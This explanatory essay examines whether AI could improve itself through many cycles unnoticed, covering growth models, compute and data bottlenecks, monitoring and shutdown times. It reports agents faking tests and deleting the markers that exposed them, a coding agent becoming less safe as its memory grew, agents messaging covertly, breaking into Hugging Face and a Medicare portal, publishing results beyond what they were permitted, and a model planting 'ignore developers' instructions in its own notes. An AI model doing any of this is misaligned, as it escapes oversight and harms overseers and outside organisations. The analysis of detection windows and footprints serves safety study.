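This kind of evolution could reach the number of generations in the popular claim. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. At that rate, a hundred thousand generations, each copied from the last, would take about three months. But each copy needs expensive chips to run on, and the descendants would be better at spreading, which needn't make them better at anything else. Selection also requires differences between copies, so the AIs would have to edit themselves or one another along the way.

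Hendrycks expects competition to have such effects even while people are in charge. Companies and armies that hand more work to AIs may outcompete those that hold back, and the AIs that spread could be the ones that deceive people or gain power. He argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour towards other species. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have also warned about "evolvable AI", systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution.

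In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to Hendrycks, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose the traits they want. People bred dogs to be friendly, and customers may likewise prefer obedient AIs, so even fierce competition needn't produce selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be dangerous if they escaped this control and reproduced on their own.

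Breeders can select only for traits they can see. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Likewise, if developers delete every AI they catch misbehaving, they may end up with AIs that misbehave without getting caught. In a small example of this, some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents deleted the markers that would have revealed their faked tests.

### Whether goals would survive

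A species has no goal that it tries to preserve as it evolves, but an AI might. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that an AI with a goal has good reason to protect it. An AI that wants to prove theorems, for example, would reject an edit that made it care about something else, because the edited version would prove fewer theorems. If this is right, a self-editing AI could keep the same goal through enormous changes in ability.

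To preserve its goals, a self-improving AI would have to predict how each edit affects them. This is hard, as editing weights is, because nobody can point to the weights that hold a goal. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed a problem that would remain even if the AI's code were perfectly readable. Suppose an AI approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well, and the successor acts on its own proofs. The AI then has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own proofs are always reliable. It can sometimes prove this about a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason with weaker logic than its parent.

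An AI that relies on tests instead of proof has to be extremely careful if it makes many changes. If each kept change has a probability *e* of altering its goal, then:

probability that the goal survives n changes = (1 − e)^n

For a goal to have an even chance of surviving 100,000 changes, the risk per change, *e*, can't be more than about one in 144,000. With only seven changes, as in the main run of AIDE², a 9% risk per change would give about the same odds.

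Small shifts could also add up to a large one, without any single edit looking dangerous, if each version compares itself only with its parent. An AI can avoid this by keeping the original and testing every new version against it, much as Lenski's team compares its bacteria with their frozen ancestors. This works only if the tests measure the goal and the AI doesn't tamper with them.

Published experiments show changes in behaviour more clearly than changes in goals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied agents that improved themselves by adding to their memories, tools, instructions or training. One coding agent refused almost all harmful requests at first but only about half after it accumulated a memory of past work, though nobody had tried to make it less safe.

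Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026; roughly, "How is AI learning to improve itself, step by step?"), a Chinese survey, gives two other examples. EURISKO, an early-1980s program that improved its own rules of thumb, learned to falsify its record of which rules had contributed to discoveries. In a more recent method called Meta-Rewarding, a model judges its own answers and then judges those judgments, and this second layer of judging drifted towards high scores.

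Some drift happens without self-editing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and when to get reviews, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Drift can also be for the better, as when reward hacking became less common over successive versions of AIDE². But people set the goals and tests in these systems from outside, and the runs kept too few changes to show what would happen to an AI's goals over thousands of rounds.

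## How gains add up over many cycles

Published runs are also too short to show how an AI's abilities would grow in the long run, so anyone asking about that has to rely on models of growth. The number of cycles settles very little by itself. Suppose a system starts at a level of 1 on some scale of ability, and its first kept change adds 0.01. Where it ends up depends on the later gains:

| Gain per cycle | Level after 1,000 cycles | Level after 100,000 cycles |
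|---|---|---|
| Each gain 0.1% smaller than the last | 7.3 | 11 |
| Always 0.01 | 11 | 1,001 |
| Always 1% of the current level | about 21,000 | a number with 433 digits |

If the gains shrink with each cycle, 99% of the improvement comes in the first 5,000 of the 100,000 cycles. A few thousand cycles are also more than enough to produce anything the popular claim describes if the gains compound. So we need to know how the gain from each cycle depends on the progress already made.

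### The growth equation

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement use this equation:

rate of growth = k × A^r

*A* is the AI's capability, *k* is a constant that sets the initial pace, and *r* determines how strongly progress feeds back on itself. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | In the long run |
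|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | *A* becomes infinite after 41 months |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. But growth could follow the curve a long way before something stops it.

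The value of *r* comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of growth = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- *L* is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.
- β, which is above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth from the same effort by 29%.

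With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. That is below 1, so progress slows down. Now suppose AI does all the research. If *C* is the computing power available and *A* is how much research the AI gets out of each unit of it, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of growth = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With a fixed number of chips, δ × C^λ is the constant *k*, and *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra research from each improvement then outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one. If λ is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 when β is 0.3 but only 0.8 when β is 0.7.

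In this derivation, *A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Ord suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence about λ and β. They estimated the returns to research, meaning the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research on it doubles. In Jones's model this is λ ÷ β. Forethought's papers also call it *r*. It passes 1 at the same point as the exponent in the growth equation, but the two numbers otherwise differ.

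In one example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Should that pattern continue, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

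The best data Eth and Davidson found are on image recognition, where Epoch AI estimates returns of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

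Those figures leave out gains from better harnesses and entirely new capabilities, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the researchers in the historical data had more computing power every year, while a software explosion would have to run on a fixed number of chips. To account for this, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, which means progress could either speed up or slow down.

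Progress could be fast at first even if it eventually fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months before progress becomes very slow. With the same first doubling but returns of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned such estimates into a forecast. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds the number of chips constant. The simulation draws its main inputs at random from wide ranges:

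| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it makes at least ten. Allowing for the time to retrain models hardly changes these results. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new kind of AI.

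In the middle case, a 900-fold increase in research labour speeds up software progress only eightfold, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and the supply of chips for their experiments doesn't grow with their numbers. After that jump, each doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the last, so most of the speed comes from the jump rather than from feedback. Davidson assumed much stronger feedback in his note on retraining, where five doublings were enough to double the pace.

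The central value of 1.2 also involves a lot of judgment. Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers stop getting bigger machines that make new methods possible, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. One more cut like the last would put it below 1. They say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

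### When each cycle takes time

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped with the next. In Ord's analysis, capability rises in steps, one per cycle, and each cycle takes time.

Suppose first that every cycle takes at least some minimum time, such as an hour. Only a finite number of cycles then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however quickly the gains grow. With *r* at 2, for example, the continuous equation reaches infinity at a definite time. The same rule applied in hour-long cycles never reaches infinity, though the number of digits in the result roughly doubles each cycle.

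If each cycle is shorter than the last and they shrink quickly enough, infinitely many fit into a finite time. For example, cycles of half an hour, a quarter of an hour, an eighth of an hour and so on all fit into one hour, as in Zeno's paradox. If they instead take an hour, half an hour, a third of an hour and so on, the total time grows without limit, and only finitely many cycles fit before any given date.

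Ord's theorem combines these observations. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The cycle times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/n hours, capability stays finite at every date, even if each cycle multiplies it by 2 raised to the power of its current value. Yet gains of only 1/n per cycle make capability infinite in a finite time if the *n*th cycle takes 1/n^1.01 hours instead.

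A process can therefore be extremely fast without growing to infinity by any finite date, and Ord considers this the more likely kind of explosion. The popular figure of 100,000 generations also fits such a schedule. If the first cycle takes a month and the *n*th takes 1/n months, 100,000 cycles take about a year, and the last takes 26 seconds. But if the gains shrink at the same rate as the cycle times, all 100,000 cycles together achieve only about 12 times as much as the first.

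Ord illustrates shrinking cycles with a 1985 scenario from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the research that had been doubling computer speed every two years. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, after which computing speed is infinite.

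Real chips would break this pattern well before then. On Solomonoff's schedule, the 11th doubling takes 17 hours and the 21st takes one minute, and in that minute someone would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and install it. Ord expects every feedback loop to have some minimum cycle time like this, even if AI can shorten it a great deal. He thinks growth could then go through four phases:

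1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

The third phase could still be dramatic. If each cycle adds 10% and the shortest possible cycle is a week, capability grows about 140-fold in a year of 52 cycles.

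Harness edits already take only seconds, but Ord expects the improvements from them to run out if the model stays the same. In one run, ELITE gained little after its first update. A better model could make more harness improvements possible, but the slower loop that produces models would then limit the rate of progress.

### Compute for experiments

AI research takes computing power as well as thought, and a million AI researchers may have little to do if the chips can run only a few experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments.

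If σ is above 1, clever researchers can make up for missing compute, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a human team of fixed size would then be enough to start an explosion.

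Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means that thinking and compute can easily replace each other. But useful experiments have also become larger, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. When Whitfill and Wu counted only experiments close to the size of the best models, σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

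The data can't show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the values of σ if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed much over the years, both values could be wrong.

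Eth and Davidson reply that the same chips can run more experiments as software becomes more efficient, and that AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, more efficient software also makes the best models more powerful, so the number of experiments that can be run on models at that level stays the same. In the same model, small experiments help progress accelerate only if AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from them, however skilled it already is.

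The supply of chips can grow, since more capable AI earns more money, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

### Data

Models have improved partly because companies trained them on more and better data, much of it from people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two ways this reliance on data could slow an AI that does its own research.

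One is a "paradigm tax", meaning that an AI may be worse at using methods it invents than methods it inherited. Current models understand today's methods well because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use them. A newly invented method has no such material, and a few AI-written papers won't replace it. The AI can produce its own training examples, but that takes time and compute.

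The other problem is data quality. So far, companies have improved their data mostly by filtering out poor material and paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Once an AI is better than the experts, it has to create examples better than any that exist, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.

Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress but argues that progress would still accelerate. If three steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and about 7 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

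This works only if the handicap stays the same at every step. If each new method takes more data to master than the last, the lack of data acts like a higher β and could stop the acceleration. Forethought also concedes that a related problem could block an explosion. Some new methods work well only in larger training runs, which Forethought counts as a shortage of compute. If progress would be half as fast without ever-larger runs, returns to research would also halve. Davidson and Houlden's central value would then fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below 1, though the 1.2 already includes some allowance for fixed hardware.

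Critics doubt that AI could automate its own research so quickly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the researcher Tom Reed argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn on the job, such as judging which experiments are promising or running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, says that a shortage of human experts already limits how fast the company can work.

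Davidson replies that people show learning can take far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more experience. An AI that discovered how to learn as efficiently as people do could pick up the missing skills quickly. But Reed thinks an automated researcher would be bad at inventing a new way to learn. The tests of original research described earlier give his view some support, at least for the models of 2026.

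### The case against sustained acceleration

An intelligence explosion would have to continue through many doublings, and past growth is a poor guide to whether it would. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this example to argue that people who predict an intelligence explosion need much better evidence than they have.

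Thorstad's central argument is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and progress continued only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad adds that even a slight increase in difficulty per cycle becomes very large over many cycles. If each cycle makes the next improvement 0.01% harder to find, the 100,000th improvement takes about 22,000 times as much work as the first.

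But by then the AI may be much better at finding improvements. If each cycle makes it 0.01% more productive as a researcher, the two effects cancel exactly. This is the same comparison between λ and β, and the history of chips doesn't clearly support Thorstad's view. While chip research became 18 times less productive, chips became about three million times better by doubling every two years. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the price of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, though they warn that the estimate may be too high. If the chips had done the research, and had become better at it in proportion to their other improvements, the gains would have far outweighed the growing difficulty.

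Thorstad denies that such gains are proportional. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

This argument depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating is also an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord points out that neither description of chess progress is clearly right. The same problem affects any measure of general intelligence, so "exponential" growth in an AI's capability may mean little unless the units are specified. For self-improvement, the useful unit would be research output, which nobody has a good way to measure.

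Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to answer. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, since both conditions in his theorem concern the whole process, not any one stretch of it. Acceleration over a few months, or the lack of it, is some evidence about what comes later, but it can't confirm an explosion or rule one out.

### Diminishing returns in long runs

Some of the longest public records of AI agents working on one research problem come from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company ran 153 trials with 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day, and continued the most promising one.

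| Model | Steps saved in the first 24 hours | Length of run | Steps saved per day after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 8.7 days | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 2.9 days | 66 |
| Kimi K3 (in Prime Intellect's own harness) | 165 | 3.6 days | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 6.1 days | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 50 | 3.7 days | 3 |

All five of these runs slowed down after the first day, as did most of the others that continued. Qwen3.8 Max sped up, saving 65 steps on the first day and another 105 before the end of the second. Fable 5 had the best result, 2,726 steps, but it made half of its gain on the first day and took more than a week to make the other half. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria also rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Two runs of the same model differ by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain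 a slowdown in so many runs.

Jones's equation predicts this slowdown for a fixed workforce. The agents improved a training program but not themselves, so the trials show ideas getting harder to find (β) without the feedback that is supposed to compensate, and they provide no evidence about λ.

The trials also show that gains don't simply add up. After adopting a new method, Kimi K3 deleted two earlier improvements that had each helped set a record but had become useless. A change can also make old failures worth retrying. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had tuned before, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. One of Fable 5's late retests saved 31 steps. The best agents kept going partly because they revisited old results this way, while weaker ones gave up on an idea after a single bad run.

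### How strong the feedback is now

Whether an explosion happens depends on how much better AI gets at research each time it improves. AIDE²'s ignition test was too small to measure this, so in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate it from industry data.

The Epoch Capabilities Index scores the capability of AI models on a single scale, and doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. For AI to supply that increase by itself, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, so a doubling of efficiency makes research only about 50% more productive. On these numbers, progress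 would slow if people and computing power stopped increasing. The feedback seems to be getting stronger, though, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the gains from newer systems as likely approaching the 15% threshold.

The 9% is a rough calculation from speedups that engineers report, and these reports vary widely. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code evidently doesn't mean proportionally more research. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company put the productivity gain at about four times, based on what staff said. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times.

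OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share. Cunningham and colleagues think the laboratories probably still spend much less on running AI systems that do research than on human staff and experiments. They ask companies to publish these amounts, because outsiders can't tell how strong the feedback is without them.

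Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. AI is likely to speed up some parts of research, particularly those where a computer can check the result, much more than others. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, an AI can make it at most twice as fast, after which progress has to come from something else. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that fade when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck. The AI could also become far better at optimizing algorithms during such a spurt without improving much at other work.

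## How long such a process could run unnoticed

The popular claim is that an AI could go through all its generations before anyone noticed. What people would have to notice depends on who started the process.

### Who started the loop

If a developer starts the loop on purpose, they will know it is running but could miss what it changes. AIDE² ran for eight days without human intervention and kept only seven rewrites. That was few enough to read, yet its makers still couldn't say which parts of the final agent drove its performance. If a loop kept 100,000 changes, a person spending ten minutes on each would need about eight working years to review them. Another AI could review them instead, but GPT-5.6 Luna missed about a quarter of the tampering planted in records it checked.

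A permitted loop can also go further than its overseers understand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example. An internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments towards the end of training. Its instructions allowed it to post the result only on an internal channel, but the model also published it on the contest's public page. OpenAI's staff knew about the task and quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries credit the idea, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

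The overseers of a permitted loop may also lose track of how capable the system has become, since they know only what their latest tests measured. The public knows even less. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement could make the jump in ability from one released model to the next much bigger, which would leave society no chance to learn from models in between.

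Finally, an AI could improve itself without anyone's permission, using computing power meant for other work. The popular claim seems to refer to this case. People would first have to discover that the process was running, and their chances of doing so depend partly on how many chips and how much electricity and money it uses.

### The footprint of 100,000 cycles

The table estimates the cost of 100,000 cycles, using costs and running times from the experiments described earlier. The estimates assume that a chip rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. Two rows also assume that fine-tuning a large model takes 64 chips for ten minutes and that a frontier training run takes 100,000 chips for three months.

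| What each cycle changes | Cost per cycle | Cost of 100,000 cycles | Chips needed to finish in a week | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, with no task scores (ELITE) | $0.80 | $80,000 | 160 | 0.2 |
| Harness, tested on 50 exercises (Fu and colleagues) | $6 | $610,000 | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| A large model's weights, by fine-tuning | $32 | $3.2 million | 6,300 | 9 |
| A tiny new model (autoresearch) | $0.25 | $25,000 | 50 | 0.07 |
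| A new GPT-2-level model | $43 | $4.3 million | 8,600 | 12 |
| A new frontier model | $650 million | $65 trillion | 130 billion | 180 million |

The three rows for new models and the one for fine-tuning leave out the cost of proposing the changes. The last two columns also assume that more chips could shorten each cycle to six seconds, which is far faster than any published loop.

Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on computing, or about $96 million a week. Either kind of harness loop would take less than 1% of a week's spending, as would training tiny models, and these amounts fit within ordinary research spending. In its test of original research, Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 chip-hours, and 100,000 autoresearch experiments would take less than three times that.

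Fine-tuning a large model or training GPT-2-level models would take 3% to 5% of the week's spending, which a laboratory could easily approve for a project. Without approval, the loop would occupy thousands of chips that other teams were waiting to use, and someone would probably ask why they were unavailable.

Training 100,000 frontier models is infeasible because it would take more than 80 years even with all the world's chips, assumed earlier to be equivalent to 30 million high-end ones. An AI also couldn't secretly go through many generations of hardware, because making even one new chip involves a factory, its suppliers and many people.

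Some self-improvement loops are cheap partly because their tests are small, but an AI would need harder tests to become a better scientist. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested each used less than $1,500 worth of model time on a six-day research project. At $1,000 per project, 100,000 such tests would cost $100 million, and they would take more than 1,600 years if run one after another.

A loop can reduce its footprint by running more slowly. Eight chips are enough to train GPT-2-level models one after another, but training 100,000 models this way would take 21 years.

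### How long real incidents took to come to light

OpenAI's agents caused a series of incidents in 2026 that show how long unauthorised activity can continue. None was a self-improvement loop, so they are only a rough guide.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. On May 12, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages in a shared internal service. An internal team saw some of this activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the later response didn't know about the messages or recognise how much they mattered.

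On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the faults it had found and resumed its tests. The agents started communicating again, and starting on July 10 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in.

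OpenAI therefore took about two weeks to see the first signs, 54 days to open a security incident, and 69 days to understand what was happening. People noticed the activity in May, but it continued. A process with a large footprint can also be easier to detect, as the traffic that caused the July outage shows.

Meanwhile, the agents had spent weeks dividing up the work, keeping notes and building on one another's discoveries without permission. This resembles what Genewein and colleagues call memetic self-improvement, but it didn't raise the agents' scores. OpenAI found that most of them had already cheated to get the answers they needed, and kept going because they misunderstood how they would be graded.

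In another incident, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered nonpublic areas of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The AI Incident Database dates this to June 18. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company told the responsible agency on September 10 and said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Some of the delay occurred in Canberra, according to emails and texts described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

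OpenAI told the agency about the breach 84 days after the activity began. The company may have discovered it earlier, so 84 days is an upper limit on the time to discovery, and the table lists discovery and disclosure separately. All times run from the start of the activity.

| Incident | Until OpenAI noticed | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages between agents, from May 12 | About 2 weeks (one team), 68 days (security alert) | At most 106 days (full report) |
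| Hugging Face break-in, from July 10 | 9 days (alert), 10 days (connection made) | 6 days (break-in), 11 days (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | At most 84 days | 97 days |
| Earliest of six incidents disclosed together, October 2025 | At most about 11 months | About 11 months |

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

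The last row comes from *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one of the six, which was close to unauthorised self-editing, an unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it kept of its own earlier work, including instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A model that reads its own notes may follow them, so such instructions can change its behaviour without changing its weights or code.

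Disclosure can also lag behind discovery. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI employees had known for weeks about a group of agents that took over a German wiki site, but the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters published the story. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and classed two as "critical". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened.

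These cases may understate how long a process can stay hidden, because they include only incidents that someone discovered. An AI that was trying to hide might also go undetected for longer than these agents, many of which left messages in plain words. On the other hand, OpenAI wasn't using its best monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the system it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

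### Noticing and stopping

OpenAI described its new monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). Automatic detectors watch models as they work and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

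The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model work being monitored. OpenAI requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The monitoring covers all tool use by OpenAI's stronger Astra models.

By November, the company could also stop a model much faster. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), research jobs stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

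The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the whole response lasts about an hour, and the halt takes less than 1% of that time. A faster halt would therefore make little difference unless people or automatic systems also decided faster. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Neither target covers the time before the monitoring system detects the activity, which could be the longest part. A halt also doesn't undo changes the system has already kept, or recall anything it has sent elsewhere. OpenAI closed its model's speedrun entry quickly, but other people had already used the idea in their programs.

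OpenAI has also paused training for longer periods to strengthen its safeguards. In the summer, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

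Public disclosure should be faster too, at least in simple cases. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI now aims to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations will take longer, and another incident like the Medicare breach would probably be one of them.

### How many cycles would fit

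The table shows how many cycles fit into three windows: OpenAI's one-hour response target, the nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to the alert, and the 68 days from the agents' first message to the same alert. It uses the cycle times measured in the experiments, with one change tried at a time.

| Kind of cycle | One hour | 9 days | 68 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (5 minutes) | 12 | 2,600 | 19,600 |
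| SIFT (10 minutes) | 6 | 1,300 | 9,800 |
| ELITE (30 minutes) | 2 | 430 | 3,300 |
| AIDE² (1.9 hours) | 0 | 113 | 858 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (4.2 hours) | 0 | 51 | 388 |
| Frontier training run (3 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these cycles would not produce a change worth keeping. At the rates in the original experiments, autoresearch would keep about 560 changes in 68 days, and AIDE² would keep about 60. In a single hour, autoresearch would probably keep none.

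However, a faster loop could reach the popular number of attempts. With 30-second training runs, a tenfold speedup that seems possible, Autoresearch would make 196,000 attempts in 68 days. It would keep about 5,600 of them, all improvements to the training of a tiny model. To keep 100,000 changes in that time, it would have to complete a cycle every 1.7 seconds.

Among the incidents, the longest delay before the public knew was about 11 months, enough time for nearly 100,000 five-minute cycles without any speedup. OpenAI may have found the problem much sooner.

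Cutting the window from 68 days to an hour allows about 1,600 times fewer cycles, which would outweigh a hundredfold speedup of the loop. With that speedup, autoresearch would make 1,200 attempts in the hour and keep about 34. However, the hour begins only when monitoring detects the activity, and other laboratories may respond more slowly.

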